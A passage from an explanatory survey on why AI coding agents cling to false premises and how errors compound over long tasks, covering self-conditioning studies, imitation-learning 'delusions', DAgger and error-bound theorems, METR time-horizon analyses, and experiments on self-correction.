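Chakrabarti also found that the models' uncertainty about the next word jumped at the first false claim of a series, then fell by half within a single token. A common method for catching false statements, which samples several answers and checks how much their meanings differ, scored the later false claims 28% to 34% lower than the first. If agents behave similarly, their uncertainty will be a much more useful warning when they adopt a false premise than once they are acting on it.

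### Thinking, checking and trimming the record

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Reasoning text alone doesn't explain this. Gemma3 models still got worse as errors accumulated, even when they reasoned in response to a prompt and their earlier turns also included reasoning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the thinking models may have been different because reinforcement learning made them aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to previous answers.

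An agent can't always ignore its previous answers. The SymPy agent's edits are in the file, and the sentence that blames `radsimp.py` stays in its record. Models that reason at length still recover poorly from their own decisive mistakes in realistic tasks, as the low recovery rates of GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 show. Thinking therefore seems to remove one cause of the problem, the habit of continuing a pattern of errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will question a premise that looks sound.

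Prompting models to check their own work helped less. Sinha and colleagues told models to re-validate their previous total at every turn and recompute it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models' accuracy hardly changed, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

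Removing old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B kept an accurate total for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and a shorter window helped more. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a debugging agent needs to remember which files it has read and which fixes have failed. If a short window drops those facts, the agent may adopt the same false premise again.

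Gumaan found that deleting a failed call and letting the model try again produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving the failure in the record, with no change in task success. Deletion restores the context that led to the failed call, and a model that always picks its most likely output will write the same thing given the same context. Replacing the call with a short software-written description of what had gone wrong worked better. This removed 76% of the rise in the failed call's log-probability while keeping the information that an attempt had failed.

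Trimming an agent's history also doesn't undo its earlier actions. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the experiments on self-conditioning had no environment for a trimmed history to contradict. They tested such contradictions in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After an agent had written to a database, they restored the database with or without that change. They also controlled whether the history showed the write as successful or failed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task.

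| State of the database | Task success when the record reports failure | Task success when the record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 45% | 28% |
| The change is present | 38% | 49% |

False reports of success hurt performance, although true ones helped. A false report lowered GPT-5.5's task success from 67% to 41%, even though the model reasoned before acting. This failure differs from self-conditioning because trusting a confirmation message is usually sensible, but it still limits what trimming can achieve while the bad edits remain in the file.

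### Treating a guess as an expert's choice

The context contains everything needed to check a running sum, but not the location of a bug. An imitator can therefore go wrong in another way when debugging.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. It correctly learns that whenever somebody opens a box, the prize is in it.

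When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Its choice becomes part of the record, which then looks just like the start of an expert's demonstration. Whichever box it picked, the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, meaning that the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

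The error comes down to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. If an expert who knew $\theta$ chose the action, then

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

If the agent chose the action without knowing $\theta$, the correct rule is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

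The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the study of causation and marks an action that the agent set for itself. The factor that disappears, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is the probability that an expert would take action $a$ if $\theta$ were true. Unlike an expert's choice, a blind guess gives no information about $\theta$, so the agent may learn from the results of its action but not from having taken it.

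### An example with two files

Suppose expert demonstrations cover 200 bugs, 100 in file A and 100 in file B, and the experts open the right file first 95% of the time. They open A first for 95 of the bugs in A and 5 of the bugs in B, so 95% of the demonstrations that start with A have the bug in A.

A student trained on these demonstrations has no information about where the bug is and opens file A at random. It should still treat the two files as equally likely to contain the bug, but it acts as if the probability that the bug is in A were 0.95.

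The student then runs a test and gets a result that appears for 80% of bugs in B and 20% of bugs in A, so it favours B by four to one.

| Runs that opened A first | Bug in A | Bug in B | Share with the bug in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before the test | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Experts who then saw the result | 19 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Students guessing, before the test | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Students who then saw the result | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |

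The student acts on a probability of 0.83 for A when the correct value is 0.20. It gave the test result exactly the right weight, but it had already counted its own guess as nineteen-to-one evidence for A, and the test's four-to-one evidence against A can't outweigh that. If it now chooses a file as the experts would, it goes back to A about 79% of the time, compared with 23% if it used the correct probability.

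Returning to A makes the problem worse. If the student counts its second choice of A as another expert opinion, the odds on A again rise by a factor of 19, and another bad test result divides them by only 4. After two such rounds, the student puts the probability of A at 0.96, higher than before it saw any evidence. Real experts would reduce this effect because they leave a file when test results count against it, so their demonstrations would show that staying with a file is weaker evidence for it than first choosing it.

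Ortega and colleagues show the same spiral in a simulation with five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. In one run, an imitator that counted its own choices as evidence played the same wrong machine on 19 of 20 turns, although only 5 of the 20 turns paid. Each time it chose that machine, it multiplied the odds that the machine was the best, compared with any other, by six. A play that paid nothing divided those odds by only three, so every loss still doubled them. Two of three such runs settled on a wrong machine. In three runs that used the correct rule, the imitator found the best machine each time.

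Reliable experts can therefore be worse teachers in this respect. Suppose that experts in the two-file example open the right file first only 70% of the time. The student then starts with a 0.70 probability that the first file is right, and the same test result lowers that to 0.37, low enough to switch. The break-even point is 80%, where the choice and the test result cancel out.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) mapped this effect in a similar game with five options. In some settings, an imitator that used the expert's rule for its own actions repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps despite constant negative feedback, and did no better than chance. Slightly changing the reliability of the expert or the feedback could switch it from complete failure to success. It succeeded over a wider range of conditions as the experts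 made more mistakes. The imitator that used the correct rule matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Those players applied the formulas directly, but Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, while in one task the student could see only whether it was running too fast or too slow. With behaviour cloning, the student did worse when given a history of its last five steps, even though the history should have helped it work out the target, because it tended to repeat its past actions. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition latching, and earlier researchers had seen it in self-driving cars that kept steering or braking as they had a moment before.

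### What expert labels change

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. A student that learns the recordings perfectly will still learn that the first file opened is right 95% of the time, because that is true in the recordings. Ortega and colleagues argue that, in general, no number of recorded demonstrations can correct the mistake without some assumption about what the expert knew.

Expert labels on the student's own choices can teach it not to treat those choices as evidence. Suppose the student opens a file at random and an expert who knows where the bug is then says what to do next. Because the choice was random, opening A doesn't predict where the bug is, and the bug is in B in 50 of the 100 runs in which the student opened A. The test result is unfavourable in 50 of those 100 runs, and in 40 of these the bug is in B. The training examples therefore pair "I opened A and the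 test came out badly" with instructions that mostly lead to B. A student that learns to predict those instructions will act on the correct 0.20 probability that the bug is in A, without being taught the formula.

The student's wrong choice has to stay in the history so that the model learns what to do after it. Training must also reward the model for predicting the expert's instruction, not for having opened A. DAgger, an algorithm that collects expert labels in states the student has reached, has this structure. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger is usually used to help a student that meets unfamiliar states, and that this benefit shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert has hidden knowledge, these labels remain necessary however capable the student is. In Swamy and colleagues' robot tasks, including the history sharply reduced performance under behaviour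 cloning but not under DAgger.

Labels can still fail to help. If nothing the student observes distinguishes A from B, the labels will average out at fifty-fifty and the student will keep guessing. The expert must also be able to detect the mistake and still correct it. A stronger model that reads the same record and accepts the same premise will label the next edit to `radsimp.py` as correct.

### Does this happen in language agents?

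The argument applies to language agents only if their training data reflects knowledge they lack, as it sometimes clearly does. For example, a developer who has maintained SymPy for years may open `sqrtdenest.py` immediately, for reasons that don't appear in the recording. A stronger model used as a teacher may also know the library better than its student.

Filtering can produce the same pattern even when the teacher is guessing. Suppose a teacher opens the right file first in 100 of 200 runs and completes all of those, but recovers in only 50 of the other 100. If the developers keep only successful runs, they have 150, and in 100 of them the first file was right. The student learns to trust a first guess as if it were right two-thirds of the time, although the teacher's first guess was right only half the time. The filter does keep 50 useful examples of leaving the wrong file, but it discards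 the 50 runs in which the teacher got stuck.

In other cases the effect should be small. Ortega and colleagues say that it disappears if nothing relevant is hidden and becomes negligible if the observations reveal the hidden fact clearly enough. An error message that names the faulty file would be clear enough. The agent's own choice has the most influence when nothing reveals that the premise is false, because little else in the record bears on the question.

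*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models with a hypothetical example. A model with no information about who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, and in the model's training data people who wrote such sentences usually knew who the author was. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model would do the same, since it would be predicting its training data correctly, and that further training on the model's own actions removes the problem. Their experiments support this only for small models playing simple games.

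They also describe a related effect that could connect the two explanations. A model trained on text from many authors learns that past actions reveal who is acting, and so how well that person will act next. After reading a page of wrong sums, it may infer a careless author and continue carelessly. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar about their own results. In the two-file example, the model infers a knowledgeable author instead. Both inferences would be reasonable if someone else had written the record. Which one a model makes may depend on whether the mistakes are visible. Wrong sums are easy to spot, while a confident edit to the wrong file looks like the work of someone who knows the code.

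Gumaan's experiment is the closest to a test in agents, and its results fit copying better than inference. A model that was weighing evidence about the right call should have responded to a message saying that the call had failed, but these models barely did. However, they were very small, and most of the failures came with an error message, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a frontier model infers from a premise that nothing has contradicted. None of these studies trained a language agent on experts with hidden knowledge and then measured how much contrary evidence it needed to change its mind. The delusion is well established in theory and in small simulations, but so far it is only a plausible explanation of why the SymPy agent keeps editing the wrong file.

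## Do small errors have to compound over a long task?

Small errors don't have to compound, but they do if the agent never repairs them. For example, if the SymPy agent never leaves `radsimp.py`, its first wrong edit will make the run fail, however competent its later steps are. If every mistake worked like this, only a nearly perfect agent could finish a long task.

### A model with and without repair

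Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of its other steps, and never repairs an error. The chance that it is still on course after $t$ steps is $p^t$. If it makes an error on 2% of steps, about 36% of runs are still on course after 50 steps ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$).

Now let the agent repair its errors. On each step, an agent that is on course slips with probability $s = 0.02$, and an agent that is off course gets back with probability $r = 0.20$. If $u_t$ is the share of runs that are off course after $t$ steps, then

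$$u_{t+1} = (1-r)\,u_t + s\,(1-u_t).$$

The share stops changing when as many runs return to the course as leave it, which happens at

$$u = \frac{s}{s+r} = \frac{0.02}{0.22} \approx 0.09.$$

The share of runs that are off course reaches 8% within ten steps and then settles at about 9%, however long the task continues.

But a single repair rate for all mistakes is unrealistic. The agents in ReInBench repaired about half of their errors, usually within a few steps, and never repaired the rest. A third version of the model allows for this by making one mistake in ten permanent, like a false premise that the agent never drops. The other nine still have a 20% chance of repair per step.

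| Assumption (2% chance of a mistake per step) | On course after 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36% | 0.004% |
| 20% chance of repair per step | 91% | 91% |
| The same, but one mistake in ten is permanent | 84% | 37% |

In the third version, permanent mistakes cause almost all failures at 500 steps. Doubling the repair rate for ordinary slips to 40% leaves the success rate at that length at 37%, because the agent was already fixing those slips fast enough. If only one mistake in twenty is permanent, the success rate rises to 58%. Training an agent to fix typos faster would therefore do little for very long tasks if the agent still kept its false premises.

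### What success rates on longer tasks can show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which a curve fitted to its results gives a 50% success rate. This measures how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent may finish much faster than a person would.

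Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the model without repair fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, if one minute of human work counts as a step. Each agent then has a half-life $h$, equal to its 50% horizon, and completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. By METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, which is fairly close. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

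People's success fell more slowly with task length. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success would halve every 1.5 hours, leaving only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the result of four halvings instead of eight.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the data may mix people of different ability.

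The agents' results don't quite fit a constant rate either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts a ratio of 3.1. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data. The new fit uses

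$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-(t/\lambda)^k\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a flattening curve of success rate against task length doesn't establish that agents become safer as they get further into a task, perhaps by recovering from errors, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one, and that half of the tasks at every length are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. At two hours it completes 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, and at four hours it still completes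 33%. If it had a 50% chance of surviving each hour of every task, it would complete 25% at two hours and 6% at four. The mixture flattens the curve even though the agent never recovers from an error and its failure rate stays constant within each task.

METR's tasks do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5's chance of solving each of these tasks had been 50%, only about 3% would have had the same outcome in all six runs.

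Repeated runs also help to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found signs that the failure rate rises as a task goes on for nine of ten frontier models in the newer dataset. Zhao found no such signs for any of the ten when looking only at tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task.

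Zhao tested that kind of assumption on chains of arithmetic. Each step computes $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$ from two lists of numbers in the prompt. The same 24 steps appeared either as a whole task or as the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a follow-up, most of the difference came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate fell to the level of a short task. The new task also had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so it's unclear from this experiment which of these changes helped.

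A minute of human work is also a poor stand-in for a step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. It rises much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although that is a tenfold increase in length and the first is fifteenfold.

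Horizons have grown quickly. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extend the measurements to newer models. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the half-life model holds, GPT-6 Astra's chance of failure is 1.7% per hour of human work, compared with about 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

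These horizon estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

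Agents therefore fail far less often per hour of work than they did in early 2025, but we can't tell from the horizon how much of this comes from repairing mistakes. An agent would gain about as much from making half as many mistakes as from making the same number and leaving half as many unrepaired.

### Why the penalty can grow with the square of the length

Imitation learning theory starts from how often the student disagrees with the expert on the expert's own trajectories, which developers can measure. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound, based on this rate, on how much reward the student can lose when it acts by itself.

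Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $e_h$ be the probability that the student would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $h$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_h$ over all steps. The proof of the bound has three parts.

1. Until its first different action, the student sees what the expert would have seen. The probability that it first departs from the expert at step $h$ is therefore at most $e_h$.
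2. After departing at step $h$, the student can lose at most one point on each remaining step, including that one. This is $H-h+1$ points.
3. Multiplying each probability by its largest possible cost and adding over all the steps gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h\,(H-h+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total number of points, $\pi^\star$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the student. In a longer task, the student has more chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can ruin more of the steps that follow.

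Suppose a student errs on 0.1% of steps, earning one point for each correct step until its first error and nothing afterwards. It loses about 1.25 points on average over 50 steps and 4.9 over 100, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If each error lost it only one point, the average losses would be 0.05 and 0.1.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that Ross and Bagnell found an environment with only three states in which the loss grows this way, so no better general bound follows from $\varepsilon$ alone. Real losses may still be far below the bound. The expert's trajectories contain no information about what the student does after its first mistake, so the bound has to cover the worst case. The loss is smaller if the student usually repairs its mistakes.

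The square also depends on awarding points at every step. Many agent tasks are pass or fail, so the whole run is worth at most one point. The loss is then at most the chance of making any mistake, which is itself at most $H\varepsilon$. This is the $p^t$ model again. With a 0.1% error rate per step over 50 steps, the chance of a mistake is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%, just under the limit of 5%.

### DAgger and the cost of one wrong action

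Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to fill the gap in the student's training data by collecting expert advice in states the student reaches.

1. Train a first student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student attempt the task and record the states it visits. In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each recorded state.
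4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new student on the whole set, and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the student that performs best.

If a student working on a SymPy task made three useless edits in `radsimp.py`, the resulting training example would contain those edits as history and the expert's next step, opening `sqrtdenest.py`, as the answer.

To see what this achieves, imagine a run in which the student chooses the first $h$ actions and the expert chooses all the rest. Let $J_h$ be its expected reward. Then $J_0$ is the expert's reward, $J_H$ is the student's, and the difference between them splits into $H$ small changes:

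$$J_0 - J_H = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(J_{h-1}-J_h\right).$$

The two runs in each bracket differ only in who acts at step $h$, with the student acting before it and the expert after it. If the student and the expert would choose the same action at that step, the bracket is zero. Otherwise, it is the harm done by one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The largest possible cost of this kind is the recoverability parameter, $\mu$. Write $Q^\star_h(x,a)$ for the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ and then letting the expert finish. Then

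$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\left[\,Q^\star_h(x,\pi^\star(x)) - Q^\star_h(x,a)\,\right],$$

and the sum above gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon'.$$

The new error rate, $\varepsilon'$, is the share of steps on which the student disagrees with the expert in states the student itself reaches. Behaviour cloning doesn't directly control this rate because it never trains on those states. DAgger does train on them, and over enough rounds it provably produces at least one student with a low $\varepsilon'$, provided that some policy the student could learn fits the expert's answers well.

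Suppose the expert loses two points recovering from a wrong edit, one for noticing it and one for reverting it. With 50 steps and a 0.1% error rate in the states the student itself reaches, DAgger's bound on the loss is $2 \times 50 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ points. The quadratic bound for the same error rate is 2.5 points. As long as the recovery loss $\mu$ stays at two points, doubling the task's length only doubles DAgger's bound.

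If a single action can ruin the whole run, then $\mu = H$ and DAgger's bound becomes $H^2\varepsilon'$, which has the same form as the bound for behaviour cloning. If an agent deletes the only backup at step 10, expert advice at step 11 can't help, because no action at that point restores the data. The agent needed to act differently at step 10. If that was its first mistake, ordinary demonstrations already cover the state it was in, because it had acted as the expert does until then.

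$\mu$ is a maximum over every possible action, including those the student would never take. An agent with a command line can nearly always run some command that destroys the work, so a guarantee based on $\mu$ would not be useful for it. The sum of brackets depends only on the mistakes the student does make, so expert advice can still help a great deal if nearly all of those are reversible edits.

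Recoverability also depends on the expert's ability, which may be far greater than the student's. The student that spent 29 turns searching for a bug might never have recovered on its own, but the mistake was only a small setback for the stronger model that took over. Recovery training tries to close this gap, for example through expert advice in the states the student reaches.

### When ordinary behaviour cloning is enough

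Foster and colleagues showed that a student doesn't always need an interactive expert to do well on long tasks, although the two bounds had suggested for some years that it does. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for training language models. This loss is $-\log q$ when the student gives probability $q$ to the expert's action.

A simplified case shows why the length of the task may not matter. Suppose the student chooses among $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert, and each policy always acts the same way in the same state. The student keeps a candidate that matches the expert on every step of $n$ demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in 1% of runs would match 1,000 demonstrations with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. This holds whether each run has 50 steps or 5,000, because a single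 departure at any step rules out the candidate.

With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to slip through by luck, but the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\log N}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn. On a pass-or-fail task $R = 1$, so the bound doesn't contain $H$ at all. With a point for every step, $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly. The logarithmic loss extends the argument to policies that choose at random, because adding up the loss over a run gives minus the log of the probability of the whole run.

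This doesn't contradict the $p^t$ model. Longer demonstrations contain more steps, so as tasks get longer, the error rate per step can fall enough to keep the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run constant. The student does well by making fewer mistakes, and the result gives no guarantee about what happens after one.

The result also requires that the student can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the same learned rule applies at every step, as when one network handles the whole task. If the student learned a separate rule for each step, the extra factor of $H$ would return. The set of candidate policies must also not grow quickly with the length of the task. If every step can earn a point and the expert acts at random, quadratic growth in error can be unavoidable, although it disappears under a condition similar to recoverability.

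Foster and colleagues trained students to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game for varying lengths of time. They scaled rewards so that the maximum for a run was the same whatever its length. On this scale, the students' losses didn't increase on longer tasks, and in the Atari game they fell slightly. Performance in simplified language-generation tests was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

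They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can beat this kind of behaviour cloning in general, even in environments where mistakes are easy to recover from. Interactive advice may still help in some cases, such as when the expert's behaviour is easier to represent in the states that matter to the student.

### A student that cannot represent its expert

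Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model may be unable to copy it exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, which statisticians call misspecification. It lists two common causes, a student with too little capacity and an expert that uses information the student can't see, as in the two-file example.

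They compare whole runs with the squared Hellinger distance, written $D^2$, which is zero when the student and the expert produce exactly the same distribution of runs. Suppose the best policy that the student could learn is at a squared distance of at most $\delta$ from the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed problems in which training with the logarithmic loss picks a different policy whose squared distance is at least of the order of

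$$\min(1,\, \delta H).$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, and ignoring constants, that is 0.05 for a run of 50 tokens and the maximum of 1 for a run of 1,000. A good student exists, but training doesn't find it, and the result gets worse as runs get longer.

More demonstrations don't solve this, because the wrong policy scores better on the training objective. Rohatgi and colleagues built a modified objective that keeps the growth roughly proportional to $H$ even in cases where the ordinary loss fails completely. They also proved that, for any objective that sums a separate loss for each token or step, the worst-case growth is at least proportional to $H$. That result covers the objectives used in interactive imitation learning, so asking the expert for more labels doesn't by itself remove the limit.

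The demonstrations contain enough information to keep errors from growing with task length. A known statistical method can find a policy within a constant factor of the best one, regardless of task length, but it is far too slow to use. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to that guarantee for a simple class of language models. These are worst-case results, so a particular small model may still copy its teacher well on long tasks.

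### Continuous actions

A language model can copy the command `git status` exactly, but a robot that should turn a joint by 12.4 degrees will nearly always be off by a small amount. Even a very good student therefore makes an error on nearly every step, and the outcome depends on whether those errors shrink or grow. If the student's corrections multiply its distance from the intended path by 1.1 at each step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps. If they multiply it by 0.9, the error shrinks towards zero.

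Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such growth can happen even where one would expect it not to. In their systems, small disturbances die away quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and the student learns only from demonstrations. If the student's policy is also smooth and deterministic, there are problems for which

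$$\text{error when acting} \;\ge\; e^{cH} \times \text{error on the expert's data},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The right-hand error is the smallest that any learning method could achieve on the expert's data, so a better training algorithm can't help.

The proof uses two possible systems, and the student can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is controlling. Each system is stable if left alone and has an expert that keeps it stable, but the expert for one would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. A student that imitates closely therefore destabilizes at least one of the systems, where its small errors grow. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signal worked better than any of the learned policies.

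A student can avoid this result by using a less simple policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable when left alone, exponential error growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

### Which results apply to a language agent

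| Result | Main condition | Does a language agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | Points at every step | Not on pass-or-fail tasks, where the bound is linear |
| DAgger's linear bound | The expert can cheaply undo any single mistake | For most file edits, but not for payments or lost backups |
| No growth with length (Foster and colleagues) | The student can represent the expert | Doubtful when a small model copies a stronger one |
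| Growth with length (Rohatgi and colleagues) | The student cannot represent the expert | Probably, in the same case |
| Exponential growth (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Continuous actions | No, because a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens |

The result from Rohatgi and colleagues applies most closely to a small agent trained on a stronger model's trajectories. Under this result, the loss can grow with task length but doesn't have to. Whether to measure length in actions or tokens is partly a choice, and a run of 50 actions may contain many thousands of tokens. A per-token error rate of one in 10,000 gives about a 2% chance of at least one error in a 200-token action.

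All of these theorems allow the state to include everything the agent has written, but including it makes their conditions harder to meet. When a robot returns to its path, it is back in a state that the demonstrations cover. A language agent that reverts a wrong edit restores the file, but its record still contains the edit and the reasoning behind it. The simple repair model assumes that an agent makes errors no more often after getting back on course than it did before. That assumption fails when a language model makes more errors after reading its own earlier ones, as in the running-sum experiments.

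Seeing the earlier actions may also make recovery harder for the expert, since the models in Letta's tests did best without them. So $\mu$ for a coding agent depends on both what the expert reads and whether the files can be restored.

On-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher's token probabilities on text that the student wrote, so it works on the same quantity as DAgger. The argument with the brackets still holds if we replace outright disagreement with the gap between the two models' probabilities. The student's loss is then at most the sum of those gaps along its own runs, multiplied by the largest loss that a single token can cause when the teacher writes the rest. However, a small student may be unable to close the gaps, and a small gap on every token still adds up over a long run.

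In these terms, the SymPy agent's false premise looks like a promising case for expert advice. An expert can easily recover by reverting the edits with one command, while a student that keeps editing the wrong file fails the whole task. But the bounds measure agreement with the expert, so they guarantee little if the expert also accepts the false premise.

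## Can a model learn to correct itself without an expert?

Expert advice is expensive, and the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from. The simplest alternative, having a model check its own work, mostly failed in early tests. Researchers have since had more success training models on their own attempts. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, puzzles or short programs, because software can check the final answer.

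### Asking a model to check its answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review in its context. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but some of those researchers had used the answer key to stop the revisions once the model had the right answer, so a revision could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

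Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds:

| Model and test | First answer | After revision, with answer key | After revision, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

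The answer key would help even a model that couldn't identify its mistakes. Each common-sense question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among those it hadn't yet tried would get half of its missed questions right within two more tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, only slightly below its actual score of 89.7%.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three-quarters of the school problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

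Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text containing a list of required words, and self-correction raised its score from 53.0% to 61.1%. But when Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%. Having several copies of a model debate each other did help on school mathematics, but with nine answers, debate scored 83.0% while a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.

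*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Self-correction could work where checking an answer was much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. Models could also revise well when they had reliable feedback from a tool such as a code interpreter, so the hard part was producing the feedback.

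An agent that runs a test gets this kind of outside feedback, which is one reason agents recover so often from errors that appear in the terminal. But a failing test doesn't always show where the fault is, as in the SymPy run.

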